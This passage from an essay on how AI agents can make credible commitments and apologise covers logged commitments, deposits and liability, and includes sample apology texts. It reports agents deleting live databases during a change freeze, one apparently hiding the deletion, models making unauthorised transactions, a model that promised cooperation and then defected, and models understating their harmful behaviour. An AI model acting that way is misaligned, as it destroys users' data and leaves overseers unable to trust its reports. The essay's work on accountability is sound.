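They also cite an older theory of teamwork by Cohen and Levesque, which holds that a team member who privately concludes that the shared goal has been reached must still make sure the others know. The same principle supports giving notice before withdrawing. In Kachel and colleagues' experiment, children protested much less when the puppet said it was leaving, and less still when it asked permission.

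Suppose Ruth's booking agent has agreed to watch fares until Friday and loses access to the airline's site on Wednesday. It should tell her on Wednesday. Before dropping the task for any other reason, it should ask her. An agent that has crashed can't give notice, so a separate program should check that it is still running and alert Ruth if it isn't. These steps mean Ruth gets more messages, and people who get too many stop reading them.

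### What an AI agent can promise

Ruth's agent may have no record of its promise by Friday unless the company stores the promise where later sessions must read it, with a date that triggers a check. This means keeping more personal data, and someone has to delete old promises.

The developer may also replace the model on Thursday. A new model could interpret "watch for a good fare" differently, but "tell Ruth if the fare drops below $400 before noon on Friday" is much harder to misread. Companies could test a new model on existing commitments before switching, and tell customers about any it can't keep.

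The hardest problem is that the company can order the agent to stop. On Gilbert's account, neither party can cancel a joint commitment alone, but here the company, a third party, can cancel it for both. An honest agent would have to add "unless the company changes my instructions" to its commitment. Only the company can promise to warn Ruth before changing them.

Models are also poor at predicting their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how they would act in situations described in general terms. Their direct answers barely correlated with their conduct (0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). The best alternative way of asking raised the correlation to 0.22. The models also understated how often they would behave harmfully. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that people could see stable differences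 in how guarded the models were, but the models' own ratings did not match what people saw (a correlation of −0.14).

An agent that says "I'll be more careful" may therefore be wrong without lying. It can more safely promise something that does not depend on its own judgement, for example that nobody can buy a ticket through it without a code from Ruth.

An instruction to ask first is weaker than a technical block, but it helps. OpenAI tested models in simulated workplaces designed to cause mistakes, with and without a policy on when to get the user's approval. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. Neither rate reached zero, since a model can overlook an instruction. A block would stop more of these transactions, but it would also interrupt Ruth when she was busy or asleep and a cheap fare was about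 to expire.

### Three ways to make a commitment

The table compares three ways in which Ruth could get a commitment that someone will watch fares until Friday.

| Commitment | What Ruth gets | What she can do if it fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare promise | The agent's word | Stop using the agent | Almost none, which is why it proves little |
| A logged and checkable commitment | Written terms, and a record of each fare check that the agent can't edit | Show that it failed, and when | Storage, privacy and someone to read the log |
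| A commitment backed by a deposit or a liable firm | The same terms and record, plus a party that must pay | Claim compensation | Money tied up, and disputes to settle |

In games run by Ufeoshi and colleagues, Gemini told its partner that it would choose the cooperative option next, and did. Claude proposed that both players cooperate and then defected. A partner could not have told from the two promises which model would cooperate, so a promise alone can reveal little about what a model will do. These are single examples and do not show how often each model keeps its word.

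A log doesn't compensate Ruth for a missed fare, and it helps her only if the terms are specific enough to check. She could use it to verify the claim "I checked the fare every hour", but no record could show whether the agent "did its best".

A deposit needs to be larger when breaches are harder to catch. Suppose a company saves $2 a job by skipping a check it has promised to make. If customers catch one skipped check in 20, the company saves $40 on average for each deposit it loses, so the deposit has to be more than $40 to remove the gain from cheating. If a log exposes half the skipped checks, anything over $4 is enough. This resembles the lower limit on apologies in the game models, where a player had to lose more by cheating than they gained.

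A deposit that deters the company may still be too small to compensate the customer. If a skipped check costs Ruth $300, a $5 deposit leaves her $295 short. The company would need to accept liability for the rest or insure against it. Insurance pays her, but it gives the company less reason to be careful unless its premiums rise after a claim.

Someone other than the company should hold the deposit and decide disputes, so that the company doesn't judge its own case. Ruth also needs a way to find whoever owes her the money. Leibo and colleagues note that a company has a registered office and that an AI agent could have a cryptographic address. A digital signature could prove which agent made the promise, but it wouldn't guarantee that anyone will pay.

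An agent's promise alone is enough for a grocery list. Someone who uses an agent to book flights should want a log, and a business that gives an agent access to its only customer database should insist that a firm be liable for any damage. Deposits favour large companies that can afford to tie up money, which is a reason not to require them for every task. Any money at stake gives the company a reason to be careful, whether or not the agent minds losing it.

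### An agent that deletes a customer's files

In July 2025, an AI agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes, wiping out records on more than 1,200 executives, according to Fortune (2025). Tom's Hardware reports that the agent apparently tried to hide what it had done. When pressed, it said it had "panicked" and made "a catastrophic error in judgment".

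In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a company that serves car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took one command and nine seconds. When asked to explain itself, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, describes 30 hours of chaos before the data was recovered.

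Suppose a photographer asks an invented company, Harbour Storage, to clear out duplicate pictures, and its agent deletes 2,140 wedding photographs that were not duplicates. A poor response might read:

> I am so deeply sorry. I panicked and made a catastrophic mistake. I know how much these photographs meant to you, and I feel terrible about betraying your trust. I have learned from this, and I promise it will never happen again.

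A better one might read:

> At 2:06 this afternoon I deleted 2,140 photographs from your Weddings folder. You had asked me to delete duplicates, and these were not duplicates. Please don't reuse your camera's memory cards, because they may still hold the newest pictures. Last night's backup has 1,985 of the photographs, and I don't know whether anyone can recover the other 155. According to the log, I compared only file names, but an engineer still has to confirm the cause. I have stopped work on your account, and Harbour Storage has blocked me from deleting files there. It has not yet fixed the fault for other customers. Harbour Storage is responsible for this loss and is sorry. Dana Reyes from the recovery team will ring you by 4:00. Her direct number and the full log are below.

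The agent could produce the poor response even if no one had fixed anything. "I panicked" describes a state of mind that the photographer can't check and an engineer can't repair. The agent also can't guarantee that the mistake will never happen again, and if it does, the agent's next promise will be less believable.

The better response gives the advice about memory cards early because it could save pictures in the next hour. The photographer can check the numbers against the backup. The agent separates what the log shows from what is still unknown, and admits that the fault remains elsewhere, which an agent trying only to reassure her would leave out. The agent leaves the recovery to people because it has just shown poor judgement about which files matter.

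The apology comes from Harbour Storage, so the company must authorise it in advance. It also needs backups, a reliable log and staff who can ring by 4:00. If nobody rings, the better response may do more harm than the poor one, because the photographer will have waited when she could have been looking for help. The company will sometimes accept responsibility for a loss that turns out to be the customer's fault.

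### Objections

*Apologies could shield developers.* A dramatic confession can make a failure of permissions and backups look like one agent's bad behaviour. After an AI agent destroyed PocketOS's production data, headlines called the agent "rogue" and focused on its confession. But a post by the company's founder, Jer Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, blamed "systemic failures" at two suppliers.

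Naming the responsible company in the error report and giving the customer the log both make this harder. The company should not ask the customer to give up any claim in return for an apology. But the company still controls the agent, the wording and usually the log, so a serious loss needs an outside investigator.

*Apologies could create false intimacy.* Leibo and colleagues warn that companion AIs designed to form emotional bonds could exploit their users. A companion that says it is ashamed gives its user a reason to comfort it, and perhaps to keep paying for it. OpenAI says its models should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age.

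When an AI system apologises, it should not claim to be suffering or ask the user to forgive it. It can still recognise that wedding photographs, for example, matter to the person who took them. Some users will want more warmth than that, and a competitor may offer it. A rule against mentioning feelings to customers could also hide something important if AI systems turned out to have them, so developers would need to investigate that possibility separately.

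*Developers may train systems to sound sorry.* Gizmodo linked the PocketOS agent's confession to chatbots' obsequiousness, and Magnus and colleagues say that a chatbot can offer only a rote apology. If training rewards whatever calms users, apologies will probably become more soothing without becoming more accurate.

Developers can reduce this risk by rewarding the accuracy of an error report separately from the user's satisfaction, as OpenAI did with confessions. They can also judge an apology by whether the system repeats the fault. Neither measure would make a system sincere, but the photographer can use an accurate report either way.

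This reply seems to conflict with the game models. A confession works because the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault, whereas an apology in the game models works because the player who apologizes gives something up. The two are compatible if the company pays for the damage and the model isn't penalized for reporting it. The company must also pay more for damage that it conceals. Suppose it owes $300 for each loss it reports, and outsiders discover one in four concealed losses. A $900 penalty for concealment would cost it an average of only $225 per concealed loss, so hiding losses would still be cheaper. If the penalty were above $1,200, the company would save money by reporting every loss, and it would have a reason to train its agents to report honestly.
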